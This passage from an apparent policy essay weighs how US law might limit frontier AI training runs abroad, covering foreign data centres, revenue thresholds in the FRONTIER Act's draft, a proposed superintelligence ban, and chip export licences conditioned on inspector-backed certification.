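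These bills focus on developers and their models, while an international limit would also have to cover data centres. The regulator could probably stop OpenAI from releasing a model in the United States even if OpenAI had trained it in Abu Dhabi, but it would need a separate power to stop the training run. American courts presume that a law applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, so a bill meant to cover foreign sites should name them.

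Foreign governments' own projects would be even harder to cover. The Great American AI Act, the draft that led to the FRONTIER Act, covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to ArcaMax. A state institute that sells nothing would fall below that threshold, however large its models were. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence outright, as Irwin reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026). Their bill is closer in purpose to MIRI's draft, but an American statute cannot by itself bind the French or Emirati government.

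Congress could still make American chip exports depend on the partner's conduct by adapting the Pressler amendment. A country's chip licences would lapse each year unless the commerce secretary certified that nobody there had trained above the limit. Reagan signed doubtful certificates for Pakistan under the original amendment, so the new law would need to let the secretary certify only if inspectors had reported the same finding.
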